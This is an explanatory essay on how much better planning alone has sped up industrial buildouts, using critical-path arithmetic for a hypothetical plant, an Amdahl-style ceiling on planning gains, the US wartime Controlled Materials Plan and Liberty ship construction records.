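# How much better planning alone has ever sped up industrial buildouts

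## What counts as a speedup from planning alone

An industrial buildout is the work of adding productive capacity, such as factories, shipyards, power plants and data centres. It runs from the decision to build until the new capacity reaches full output. Economists call the delay between investing in capacity and being able to use it the time to build. *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used dates from newspapers and trade journals and found that this delay averages around two years for new plants in most industries. *K Wasn’t Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) found a median of 2.5 years and a mean of 3.5 across Indian projects that included steel plants, canals and airport terminals, with one in ten taking a decade or more.

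Admirers of very fast buildouts often credit good organisation. But a fast project may also have had more workers and machines than usual, crews who had built the same thing many times, or a government that approved permits with little scrutiny. The planning gain is only the time saved by better sequencing, ordering, allocation or information, with labour, equipment, materials, technology and legal requirements held fixed.

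The size of that gain matters to people who forecast very fast industrial growth driven by AI. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of about three within that coming from better-run organisations. That factor is based on the productivity gap between top firms and the average firm, not on any record of how long things take to build. Other forecasters leave the gain out. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its output in well under two years, including construction delays. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* assumes ordinary human managers throughout.

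### From the decision to full output

A buildout has roughly seven phases, which overlap in practice. In front-end planning, before anyone approves the project for construction, engineers decide what the plant will make, survey the site and estimate the cost. Designers produce the drawings, and the owner applies for permits. Procurement means ordering equipment and materials, each of which has its own lead time, the wait between order and delivery. After construction, engineers test the finished plant during commissioning, and operators raise it to its designed output during ramp-up.

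Planning a building may take as long as constructing it. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, followed about 260,000 American projects to build offices, hotels, apartment blocks, shops and warehouses. Weighted by value, the projects that got built spent about a year and a half in planning, from the first concept through design to bidding, and another year and a half under construction. The sample doesn't include factories, which also need specialised equipment.

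A planning stage can be long because the developer chose to wait, and better scheduling would not shorten that wait. Projects that developers later abandoned had spent an average of more than two years in planning, which Glancy and colleagues attribute to the value of waiting when a project's prospects are uncertain.

### One small plant

Suppose a small plant needs six tasks. The permit takes 5 months, and nothing else can start without it. The equipment takes 12 months to arrive. Meanwhile, the builders need 4 months for the foundations and then 6 for the building. Installation needs both the building and the equipment and takes 3 months, and testing then takes 2.

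To schedule this, a planner works forward from the first day, starting each task as soon as everything it depends on is complete, which gives the finishing date. The planner then works backward from that date to find the latest each task could start without delaying the finish. The difference between a task's earliest and latest start is its float.

| Task | Length (months) | Earliest start | Latest start | Float |
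|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment delivery | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Foundations | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Building | 6 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Installation | 3 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Testing | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The plant takes 22 months. Permit, delivery, installation and testing form the critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling standard from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, defines the critical path as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities. The foundations and the building share 2 months of float, so if the foundations run 2 months late, the building has none left.

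Halving the foundation time saves no time overall. The building would be ready in month 13 instead of month 15, but would stand empty until the equipment arrived in month 17.

Ordering the equipment while the permit is pending saves 2 months. If the buyer places the order on the first day, the equipment arrives in month 12, the building is ready in month 15, and the plant finishes in month 20. The critical path now runs through the foundations and the building, and the equipment has 3 months of float. The buyer could therefore wait until month 3 to order and the plant would still finish in month 20, but there would be no margin for a late delivery.

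Saving those 2 months carries a financial risk, because if the authorities refuse the permit, the owner will have bought machinery for a plant that can't be built. If the chance of refusal is one in ten and the machinery resells at half price, the expected loss is 5% of the equipment bill. The saving still counts as a planning gain because it required no extra workers or machines, but it is only available to firms that can bear the risk.

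Lead times in some industries are now much longer than 12 months. Large power transformers take two to four years from most manufacturers, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center?*. If the small plant needs a transformer with a 24-month lead time, the total rises to 34 months. Ordering it on the first day cuts the total to 29 months, saving only the five-month permit period. The remaining wait is the manufacturer's queue, which rearranging work on the site can't shorten.

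A planner can also shorten a task by spending more on it, for instance on extra crews or shifts. Schedulers call this crashing. Mercier and Nunnally (1965), in *The Critical Path Method*, work through a machine component that normally takes 6 units of time and costs $100 to make. Crashing the cheapest critical task cuts the time to 5 units and raises the total cost to $105. After that, other tasks become critical too, and each further cut costs more. The shortest possible schedule takes 3 units and costs $165.

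Crashing is easy to confuse with planning because choosing which task to crash is a planning decision. Before critical-path scheduling, managers usually responded to a late project by adding manpower across the board, a habit that Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, call "beating the project to death". A manager who moves an existing crew from a task with float to one without any has made a planning gain. If the manager hires a second crew instead, the time saved comes mostly from the extra spending, however well the manager chooses where to put the crew.

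### What else makes a buildout fast

Extra labour and machinery are the most obvious alternative to better planning as an explanation for a speedup. Fernandes and Rigato cite the Pentagon, which the US government built ahead of its original schedule during the Second World War, with workers on site around the clock. The budget was $35 million and the final cost was $63 million. Their own evidence suggests that firms routinely weigh speed against cost. When bank audits in India after 2015 reduced credit to some firms more than others, the harder-hit firms started fewer new projects and finished their ongoing ones sooner. Fernandes and Rigato argue that a firm short of credit values early revenue more, so it pays to speed up whatever is nearly complete. If that is right, firms in ordinary times deliberately build more slowly than they could to save money, and idle months in a schedule may be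 part of that choice.

Learning by doing, the growth in productivity that comes from making more of the same thing, can also speed up a buildout. The tenth small plant will probably go up faster than the first, even under an identical plan. A planning gain can show up on the first plant, whereas learning needs repetition, which helps to tell them apart. But the two overlap, since some of what people learn by the tenth plant is how to plan it.

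A speedup from new technology can also look like one from planning. Suppose the owner of the small plant has ordered the equipment on the first day, and the builders then switch to a prefabricated shell that goes up in 3 months instead of 6. The plant finishes in month 17 instead of month 20, and the shell accounts for the 3 months saved. Someone had to organise the factory work and the deliveries, so the boundary is not sharp, but a planner with the old materials could not have saved that time.

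A builder can also finish sooner by delivering less. Dropping the 2 months of testing gives a 20-month plant, which saves as much time as ordering the equipment early, but it may lead to a slow ramp-up or to rework, meaning redoing work that was done wrong the first time. Building a smaller plant saves relatively little time. In the Indian data, a project 1% larger takes 0.18% longer, so a project half the size takes only about 12% less time. Koeva Brooks found that lead times were generally not sensitive to size.

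Finally, a project may finish sooner because the rules changed. If a government cuts the permit time from 5 months to 2, the small plant finishes 3 months earlier even though nobody planned better. But if the owner gets the permit sooner by filing a complete application that spares the permit office a round of questions, that counts as a planning gain, because the legal requirement hasn't changed.

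### Faster by which measure

People who write about industrial speed use at least four measures: duration, throughput, labour productivity and cost. A gain in one may not appear in the others. Duration is calendar time from a stated start to a stated finish. Throughput is the number of units finished per month or year across a yard, an industry or a country. Labour productivity is output per hour worked.

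Throughput and duration are the measures that most often diverge. A contractor with ten small plants always under way, each taking 22 months, finishes between five and six a year. With twenty under way it finishes about eleven, though each plant still takes 22 months. A country can therefore multiply its output of ships or power stations without building any one of them faster, provided it can find the workers and sites to run more projects at once.

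Raising labour productivity does little to shorten a project. Suppose better management raised productivity by 17% in all the hands-on work at the small plant: foundations, building, installation and testing. Faster work on the foundations and the building would not bring the finish date forward, because those tasks have float. Installation and testing together would take about 4.3 months instead of 5, so the plant would finish its 22-month schedule roughly three weeks early.

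The measured speedup also depends on the start and finish dates used. With the early equipment order, the small plant takes 20 months from the permit application and 15 months from groundbreaking. A press release will probably use the 15-month figure. Compared with the original 22 months, that looks like a saving of 7 months, but 5 of those come only from starting the count later.

### The ceiling on any planning gain

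Suppose planning can act on a share *p* of a project's duration, and shortens that share by a factor *s*. Take the old duration as 1. The part that planning cannot touch still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the last term approaches zero, so the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). The argument comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were data-management housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Amdahl concluded that the whole could run only five to seven times faster, however many processors a designer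 added for the remaining work.

| Planning shortens its share by | Speedup if *p* = 0.25 | Speedup if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 3 times | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 10 times | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 2.00 |

At the values in the bottom row, a 22-month project would take 16.5 months or 11 months. The size of *p* matters more than whether the planner is good or perfect. To finish a project three times as fast through planning alone, *p* would have to be at least two-thirds, even if planners eliminated all the time they could affect.

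Even these figures overstate the speedup, because the formula assumes that tasks run one after another. In the small plant, the equipment wait is 12 of the 22 months, a *p* of about 0.55. If that wait is cut to a third, the formula gives a 14-month project. The project would actually take 20 months, because the foundations and the building, which used to have float, now set the finish date. To get near the ceiling, a planner has to shorten all the long chains of tasks together.

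The formula also applies to one project of fixed size. It doesn't limit throughput, which can rise as long as there are workers, machines and sites to start more projects in parallel.

### Evidence that would isolate planning

Famous successes are poor evidence because people chose them for being fast. Forethought, for instance, cites Tesla's Shanghai plant to support the point that ambitious factories can go up in under a year. The example shows that such a speed is possible, but not how often others tried the same methods and failed, or how much the methods contributed. A skewed distribution makes the problem worse. In the Indian data, a few very late projects raise the average so much that the median project beats it by a year, so almost any success will look impressive by comparison.

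Studies that cover only completed buildings also leave out most cases in which the planning went badly or the site turned out to be unworkable. Glancy and colleagues found that developers abandoned roughly 40% of projects, by value, during planning, but finished over 99% of those that reached construction.

Before-and-after comparisons are better when the inputs stay constant. Ideally, a yard or plant with a steady workforce keeps the same machines and product, and changes only how managers sequence the work and order the parts. People also learn on the job during that time, so the comparison needs a second site that kept its old methods.

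Researchers can also compare similar plants run well and badly. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used a mandatory US Census survey of some 35,000 factories, covering 2010 and 2015, that scored each plant on how it monitored production, set targets and rewarded staff. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of management scores accounted for about 22% of the gap between the same percentiles of productivity. This is a large share, similar to that of research and development, but other factors account for most of the gap. If management explained the same share of Forethought's threefold gap, measured in logarithms as is usual for productivity, it would account for a factor of about 1.3. This is a rough extrapolation, and the survey didn't ask about construction schedules. Still, it suggests that better organisation doesn't explain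 the whole gap between top firms and average ones.

Highway contracts give more direct evidence because the outcome measured is calendar time. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, compared otherwise similar California road projects from 2003 to 2008, some of which the state had awarded through auctions that rewarded early completion. Contractors finished those 30–40% faster. The technology and legal requirements were presumably much the same, so the ordinary projects could have been finished much sooner. But procurement costs also rose, and the 30–40% figure does not separate better sequencing from extra shifts. It is better read as the combined effect of planning and spending more to finish sooner.

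Randomised trials deal with the selection problem directly. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that had not received it. Productivity rose 17% in the first year, through better quality and efficiency and smaller inventories. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) found that by 2017 the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, but a significant performance gap remained. This is strong evidence that management by itself raises output, but it concerns running a weaving plant, and the small-plant arithmetic above shows how little a 17% gain might shorten the time it takes to build one.

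Nobody can randomise a war economy or a national permitting system, so the nearest substitute for an experiment is monthly data from before and after a dated reform. New workers, new machines and accumulated practice mostly arrive gradually, so they should raise monthly output gradually, while a new system for allocating materials can take effect within a few months. If output jumped soon after the reform while employment and equipment grew no faster than before, that would suggest planning was the cause. The evidence would be stronger if output jumped more in the industries that the reform affected most, which is how Fernandes and Rigato used the Indian bank audits. Annual totals cannot isolate the effect of planning, because the other factors also have time to change within a year.

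## American war production and the Controlled Materials Plan

The American war economy is probably the most famous industrial surge attributed to planning. In May 1940 the US Army's stock of 500-pound bombs was about 12,000. Between July 1940 and August 1945 it bought more than 33 million aircraft bombs, according to *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study by the defence think tank CSBA. Most historians have given much of the credit to the Controlled Materials Plan, under which the government rationed steel, copper and aluminium. The Plan began on a known date and the government measured munitions output every month, so output before and after it can be compared.

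### Conversion and the flood of contracts

President Roosevelt appointed an advisory commission in May 1940 to speed up munitions contracts, and replaced it twice before the United States entered the war. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, about 15% of American industrial production was for the war effort, according to *Defensive War*, part of the government's official history of the war agencies. The next month Roosevelt created the War Production Board and gave its chairman, the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, authority over industry and raw materials. Nelson let the Army, the Navy and the other procurement agencies continue to buy the weapons.

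Much of the early capacity came from existing factories. Car production stopped in February 1942, and the car makers then built more than half of all aircraft engines and 80% of tanks and tank parts, as Gropman recounts in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. International Silver, a tableware company, switched to making automatic rifles, surgical instruments and gasoline bombs.

Money was no longer a limit. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months of Pearl Harbor, and the procurement agencies signed over $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had produced in its best year. Nobody checked whether the orders fitted together. Locomotive works began making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. The agencies also paid for new factories that they could not supply with workers or metal, and building them used up steel and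 labour that other projects needed.

### Why every contract became urgent

Officials gave each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings initially ran from A-1 down through the Bs and Cs. Contractors could pass their ratings on to their suppliers.

Suppose a steel mill can roll 100 tons of plate this month and has orders for 150 tons. If 60 tons carry the top rating, the mill can roll those first. If all 150 tons carry it, the ratings don't show which orders matter most, and 50 tons of top-rated orders will have to wait.

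Ratings drifted towards the top because nobody gained by assigning a low one. An official who rated everything A-1 could escape blame if a project ran late, and contractors did the same for their suppliers. Historians call this priority inflation. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later they added AA and AAA above it. The ratings also never expired, and the people issuing them did not limit the total to the available supply. *Defensive War* compares a priority by this stage to a "hunting license". In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines shut down briefly because materials had run out.

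### From factory forms to allotment numbers

The Board first tried to replace priorities with the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory for metal-using industries in 1942. Each manufacturer reported its orders, their ratings, its stocks of metal and its needs for the coming months. The Board added up the reports, compared the totals with expected supply, and told each plant how much of each material it could buy in the next quarter. In principle this was an improvement, because the Board could avoid sending steel to a plant that lacked the copper it needed to use it. The reports also uncovered large excess inventories.

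Opponents, chiefly in the Army, argued that the Board couldn't run such a system from Washington. Many component makers didn't know which weapons their parts would end up in, so they couldn't say how urgent their needs were. The allocations were also based on existing orders, which made it hard to fit in new contracts. And if a clerk lost a form, a plant making an essential part might have to close.

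Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board in September 1942, replaced the scheme with the Controlled Materials Plan. It worked in six steps:

1. Seven claimant agencies, including the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes would need. Their contractors supplied bills of materials, which list the metal in one finished unit.
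2. The Board compared the combined estimates with the supply it expected that quarter.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee divided the metal among the agencies.
4. Each agency trimmed its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors. Every share came with an allotment number identifying the programme and the month.
5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their subcontractors, along with the number.
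6. The firm that bought the metal wrote the number on its order. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the Board.

A firm that cheated faced a $10,000 fine, and the person responsible faced a year in prison. Makers of standard goods with many customers got their allotments directly from the Board.

An allotment number worked better than a priority rating because it covered a fixed quantity of metal in a fixed month. An agency could still exaggerate its needs, but it could no longer issue claims to more metal than there was by calling everything urgent. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, regard the Plan as a retreat from central planning. The Board now controlled three metals instead of a long list of materials, and it let the agencies and contractors decide which plant got what.

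The Board announced the Plan on 2 November 1942, started it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the Plan deal almost entirely with staffing, so the delay may have come from a shortage of people who understood materials control and would move to Washington.

### What the monthly figures show

The case for the Plan rests largely on the growth in munitions output between 1942 and 1943. Output rose by a factor of 1.78, from $31.6 billion to $56.4 billion at constant prices. The journalist Eliot Janeway argued in 1951 that the Plan had caused the increase, and many later historians agreed. Other estimates of war output, which try to correct for unreliable wartime prices, give smaller but still large increases, by factors of 1.56 and 1.68.

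Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested Janeway's claim against the Board's monthly index of munitions production. When the Plan became compulsory, output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Even if the Plan caused the entire remaining rise, it increased output by only 16%.

They also looked for trend breaks, the months in which the growth rate changed. They tried a break at each possible date and tested whether the best one improved the fit by more than chance would. Growth in total munitions changed in January 1942 and again in December 1943. The table gives the estimated growth in index points per month, with an extra column for products whose trend also changed between those two dates.

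| Product | Before January 1942 | From January 1942 | After a break in between | After the last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All munitions | 0.65 | 4.35 | none | −0.77 |
| Ships | 0.71 | 4.50 | none | −1.43 |
| Guns | 0.59 | 6.17 | 2.00 (January 1943) | −2.54 |
| Ammunition | 0.93 | 2.45 | 2.84 (February 1943) | 2.49 |

Between early 1942 and late 1943, output growth sped up only for ammunition and slowed for guns. The change in ammunition came two months before the trial of the Plan began. A large annual increase doesn't require growth to have sped up in 1943, because output that climbs by 4.35 points every month averages 52 points more in one year than in the year before.

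Landon-Lane and Rockoff also regressed monthly output growth on unemployment and on whether the Plan was in force. The Plan's estimated effect on total munitions was 1.16 percentage points a month, but this was statistically insignificant. The margin of error runs from roughly −4 to +7 points a month, so a large effect can't be ruled out. The 86% figure is much stronger evidence because it limits how much growth was left to explain.

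The Plan might still have kept output from collapsing once it was high. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, since a factory with trained workers and established suppliers can normally keep producing as long as orders arrive. The factories that stopped in 1942 had orders and workers but no metal, which is a reason for some caution about this argument. Whether the Plan prevented more such stoppages depends on how scarce metal still was in the second half of 1943.

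### The allotments that nobody used

The Plan's own accounts suggest that metal was no longer very scarce. The agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943, 27% more than the expected supply. The Board gave them 16.7 million, of which they passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors.

| Metal in 1943 | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to contractors |
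|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, third quarter (million tons) | 14.75 | 16.38 | 15.26 |
| Carbon steel, fourth quarter (million tons) | 15.38 | 16.70 | 15.89 |
| Copper, third quarter (million pounds) | 355 | 383 | 337 |
| Copper, fourth quarter (million pounds) | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium, third quarter (million pounds) | 660 | 697 | 664 |
| Aluminium, fourth quarter (million pounds) | 782 | 728 | 686 |

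More allotments apparently went unused further down the chain. An allotment is valuable only if people want more metal than they can buy without one. Some agencies had overstated their needs, some had cut programmes after receiving their allotments, and some contractors had found metal elsewhere. Others held allotments back as an emergency reserve, the only one of these reasons that suggests a shortage.

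The mills' output suggests that the shortage was ending even without the Plan. Copper production peaked in June 1943, before the Plan was compulsory, aluminium in October, and steel in March 1944. Production of each metal then fell because orders fell, while the mills had capacity to spare. The unused tickets could still be a sign that rationing worked, because firms stop hoarding once they trust the supply. That explanation is most plausible for carbon steel, where the allotments that reached contractors still exceeded expected supply by about 3%.

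By then the worst bottlenecks were often in components. A shipyard might have all the steel it needed and still wait for valves or motors, according to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history. Manufacturers with too many top-rated orders filled them in the order they arrived, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something urgent. From February 1943 the Board approved and froze delivery schedules for the scarcest components. In June it added a scheme that traced each part through the chain of subcontractors to a particular weapon, which it made compulsory in September. It simplified the scheme five months later because clerks with paper forms could not keep up with so much detail. The controls on components did not visibly speed up total munitions output either.

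### Could the announcement have worked early?

The Plan was public for eight months before it became compulsory, so firms might have changed their behaviour in advance. On 1 October 1942, after Eberstadt's appointment but before the Plan was public, Bernard Baruch, who had run American war production in the First World War, telegraphed Roosevelt to predict that a large increase in every line of production would begin within 60 days.

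Landon-Lane and Rockoff think an early effect is unlikely. Manufacturers had already seen several systems fail, and *Business Week* put "final" in quotation marks when it reported the new one. Announcing strict rationing several months ahead also gives firms a reason to hoard metal while they can.

The trend breaks suggest that announcing the Controlled Materials Plan did not speed up munitions production overall. If it had, growth should have picked up in the winter of 1942–43 across the products that used the controlled metals. Growth in ammunition production did pick up, but growth in gun production slowed in January 1943, and total munitions production stayed on the trend it had followed for a year. The announcement may have had an early effect on ammunition alone, though heavier fighting could also explain the faster growth.

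### Time to build and the gold rush of 1942

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest instead that munitions arrived late because factories take time to build, and that much of the coordination came from the profit motive. They compare 1942 to the California gold rush of 1849. The government offered generous prices and took on much of the risk, and firms and workers rushed to the opportunities without anyone assigning them. After-tax corporate profits rose from $6.1 billion in 1939 to $9.0 billion in 1942, in 1939 prices. Alcoa, an aluminium company that critics had accused of expanding too slowly, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 after the government offered it profitable contracts at little risk.

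Records of individual plants give a rough idea of the delay. Work on a TNT factory in Tennessee began on 6 October 1941, and the first two of the twelve production lines in its original design were running at capacity by July 1942, about nine months later, according to *More History of VAAP*. A fuse and detonator plant in Arkansas took over 17 months to go from approval in June 1941 to peak production in November 1942, by the dates in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *World War II Ordnance Plants*. Construction alone could be faster. TIME's *Arms for the Ships* reported that a 15-building naval ordnance plant near Detroit had gone up in seven months. But TIME's *Powder, Shot & Shell* reported that only one of six new small-arms ammunition plants was producing, and that some of the others were at least six months from doing so.

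If plants typically took 9 to 17 months from order to full output, those ordered in the first half of 1942 would have reached it between October 1942 and November 1943. Total munitions output stopped climbing in December 1943. The agencies had also started far fewer plants after mid-1942, so fewer were left to open by the time growth stopped. The timing fits well with an explanation based on build times, but the evidence comes from very few plants, and falling demand also helped end the growth.

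The acceleration in January 1942 came too soon to have come from plants ordered after Pearl Harbor. It must have come from factories begun in 1940 and 1941, or from existing factories that switched products. Employment figures are consistent with a backlog of unfinished capacity. Between September 1941 and September 1942, the munitions workforce grew by 38%, from 6.1 to 8.4 million, while output per worker nearly tripled. Workers could hardly have become three times as skilled in a year, so many of those employed in September 1941 were probably still training, or preparing plants that hadn't yet delivered anything.

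These war plants took less time to build than ordinary new factories in peacetime, which Koeva Brooks found took about two years. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from planning, because the government also financed many of the plants, gave them first claim on materials, and changed the contracting rules. In March 1942 Nelson told officials to negotiate contracts instead of inviting competing bids, which Gropman says saved an enormous amount of time. The usual contracts covered a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, so builders had little reason to save money.

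The market half of the explanation is weaker, because the government banned competing uses of the resources munitions makers needed, which no government did for gold miners in 1849. The Board issued about 350 orders restricting the manufacture of particular goods and about 400 prohibiting particular uses of scarce materials, most of them in 1942, when munitions output was growing fastest. Nobody has separated the effect of those bans from the effect of profits. Even if the bans had a large effect, they worked mainly by moving labour, machines and metal from civilian industry to munitions makers, so most of that effect was not a gain from better planning.

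### Cutting impossible targets

The feasibility dispute, an argument over whether the military's targets were achievable, is a better candidate for a planning gain. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes how the economists Robert Nathan, who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who worked for it, used estimates of national output and the labour force to challenge the demands of Roosevelt and the armed services. In January 1942 the Board counted about $60 billion of military programmes for the year, against a feasible maximum of about $40 billion. By October the programmes for 1943 had reached $115 billion, which Nathan told the Board was impossible.

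Excessive targets can slow production. Suppose the mills can supply enough steel for ten ships a month, and shipyards start fifteen. If the yards share the steel equally, no ship has all its steel until halfway through the second month. If they start ten and hold back five, the first ten have all their steel after one month, and the other five get theirs no later than before. Something similar was happening in 1942, when inspectors found yards holding steel that they couldn't use for 18 months, while other yards needed it for escort vessels to fight submarines.

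The military eventually gave way. Under a compromise that autumn, according to HistoryNet, production goals were not to be far above the estimated maximum. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in May, rose to $40 billion in September, and dropped to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered that year. The November cut came too late to redirect much work in 1942. The spring cuts were early enough to help but left the programme well above what industry could produce, and production lines still ran out of materials that summer.

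Cutting the targets counts as a planning gain because it required no extra labour or materials, though the size of the gain is unknown. Total munitions output did not accelerate after the compromise, but the monthly index would miss much of the benefit. The index counts each tank at a fixed price, whether or not the Army has a ship to carry it, so a better balance between tanks and ships could have helped the war effort without raising the index.

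The planners also underestimated what the economy could produce. Industry produced about 10% more in 1942 than their theoretical maximum. Nelson doubted that the economy could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but the forces exceeded that by more than a million and were well supplied, according to Gropman. If the military had accepted every estimate as a hard limit, the country might have produced less than it did.

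### More output from less efficient factories

Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell by 3.7% a year in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1944 (Field 2023, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*). Manufacturers still produced far more in total because they used far more labour and equipment.

In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) calculates manufacturing productivity growth between 1941 and 1948 from annual growth of 1.98% in output, 1.94% in hours worked and 3.90% in capital. Labour has a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, so productivity growth is 1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 3.90), or about −0.55% a year. Field's 2023 estimate for the same period is −1.4%, so the size of the decline depends on the data. Estimates that end during the war are even less certain, because nobody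 knows what a bomber would have cost in a normal market.

Field blames the fall in productivity on the abrupt change in what factories made, along with shortages and hoarding. In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Field describes 1942 as chaotic, with managers and workers switching from familiar products to unfamiliar ones, and production stopping and starting as supplies ran out. Japan had also cut off nearly all supplies of natural rubber by April 1942. Productivity partly recovered in 1943 as people gained experience, then fell again in 1944 when the product mix changed once more.

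This is compatible with the rapid rise in output per munitions worker, because that output started very low. Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 war industries were still only about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. Each worker who moved from making tractors to making tanks could therefore lower average manufacturing productivity, even while tank factories were improving quickly.

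Hoarding and stoppages are failures of coordination, so better planning could presumably have avoided some of the decline. Productivity fell 3.7% a year for three years, or about 11% in total, so preventing the whole decline would have given roughly 12% more output in 1944 from the same workers and machines. The loss from poor coordination could have been larger than that, since growing experience was raising productivity at the same time. It could also have been much smaller, because car workers would still have had to learn to build aircraft engines even if steel had been allocated perfectly.

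## Liberty ships

Records of the Liberty ships show how much faster builders became at making a particular product, which the monthly munitions index can't show because it adds up thousands of different products. Liberty ships were plain cargo ships based on a British tramp steamer, and American yards built 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945 (Bourneuf 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*). The US Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, kept the design nearly constant and recorded the dates and labour hours for individual ships.

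### From steel plate to finished ship

Shipbuilders traditionally did most of the assembly on the ways, the berths where they laid a ship's keel and later launched it. Workers riveted pieces of steel into place one at a time. The Liberty yards moved much of this work inland. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) describes most of the yards as laid out like a conveyor belt. Steel entered on the landward side and passed through a prefabrication area, where workers welded it into large sections. Rails or cranes carried the sections to the ways, where crews joined them into a hull. The yard typically laid a new keel within a day of launching a ship, while other crews painted and wired the launched ship at an outfitting dock.

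Prefabrication let more people work on one ship at the same time, and in better conditions than on an open slipway. Workers could also position the plates to suit automatic welding machines. People who had never built a ship could learn welding more easily than riveting. According to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021), sections often weighed up to 45 tons, and a typical ship in 1943 took about 85 days: 35 in fabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 in outfitting.

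### Why time on the ways set a yard's output

A yard's output depended mainly on how many ways (building berths) it had and how long each ship occupied one. A yard with 14 ways that took 60 days per ship on each would launch one every 4.3 days, or about 85 a year. At 30 days per ship, it would launch about 170 a year with the same ways. Calship, a large Los Angeles yard that Bourneuf lists as having 14 ways, delivered 109 Libertys in 1942 and 166 in 1943, not counting tankers.

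When a yard halves the time each ship spends on the ways, the rest of the yard has to keep up. If outfitting takes 10 days per ship, the slower yard has two or three ships at its docks at any time, and the faster one has four or five. If fabrication takes 35 days, the number of ships in sections rises from about 8 to about 16, so the yard needs twice the floor space. Steel and engines must also arrive twice as fast. These demands create new bottlenecks, and removing them usually costs money.

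### How much faster the yards became

Bourneuf gives the average time from keel laying to delivery for every month of the programme.

| Month | Yards delivering | Ships delivered | Average days per ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | 2 | 3 | 241 |
| June 1942 | 9 | 51 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 12 | 82 | 55 |
| May 1943 | 15 | 120 | 58 |
| December 1943 | 12 | 118 | 42 |
| December 1944 | 8 | 44 | 49 |

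The best yards did better than this. The average across the six yards Thompson later studied had fallen to about 30 days by late 1943. Time reported that West Coast yards had averaged 309 days on somewhat smaller ships in the First World War.

Monthly deliveries did not depend only on how long each ship took to build. Between December 1942 and May 1943, deliveries rose by nearly half, even though the average ship took slightly longer, because more yards were delivering. Between May and December 1943, the average build time fell by more than a quarter, but monthly deliveries stayed flat because three fewer yards were delivering Liberty ships.

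Economists often quote a simple average of about 40% a year for the growth in labour productivity. Hours per ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944, so output per hour rose by 122% in three years, or about 30% a year compounded.

The keel-to-delivery figures exaggerate the speedup because they leave out the work that yards did before laying the keel. A yard that moves a month of welding from the ways to the prefabrication area cuts a month from its recorded time, even if the ship takes just as long to build. Adding 35 days of fabrication to the 42 days recorded in December 1943 gives 77 days, less than a third of the 241 days recorded in January 1942, which also left out any early fabrication. Yards were therefore building ships at least three times as fast by December 1943, but probably not six times.

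### Practice or investment

For decades economists treated the Liberty ships as a model case of learning by doing. Leonard Rapping's study of 1965, which Thompson summarises, pooled data from fifteen yards and fitted the equation

monthly output = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

where W is the number of ways, L is hours of labour, Y is everything the yard has produced so far, and t is calendar time. The exponent γ measures learning. Its average across Rapping's six regressions was 0.23, so doubling a yard's cumulative output raised its monthly output by a factor of 2^0.23, or about 17%, from the same labour and ways. Calendar time had no significant effect. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple added labour turnover in 1990 and got similar results. They also reported that yards forgot much of what they had learned, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*,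 used better records and found that the rate of forgetting was much smaller and might well be zero.

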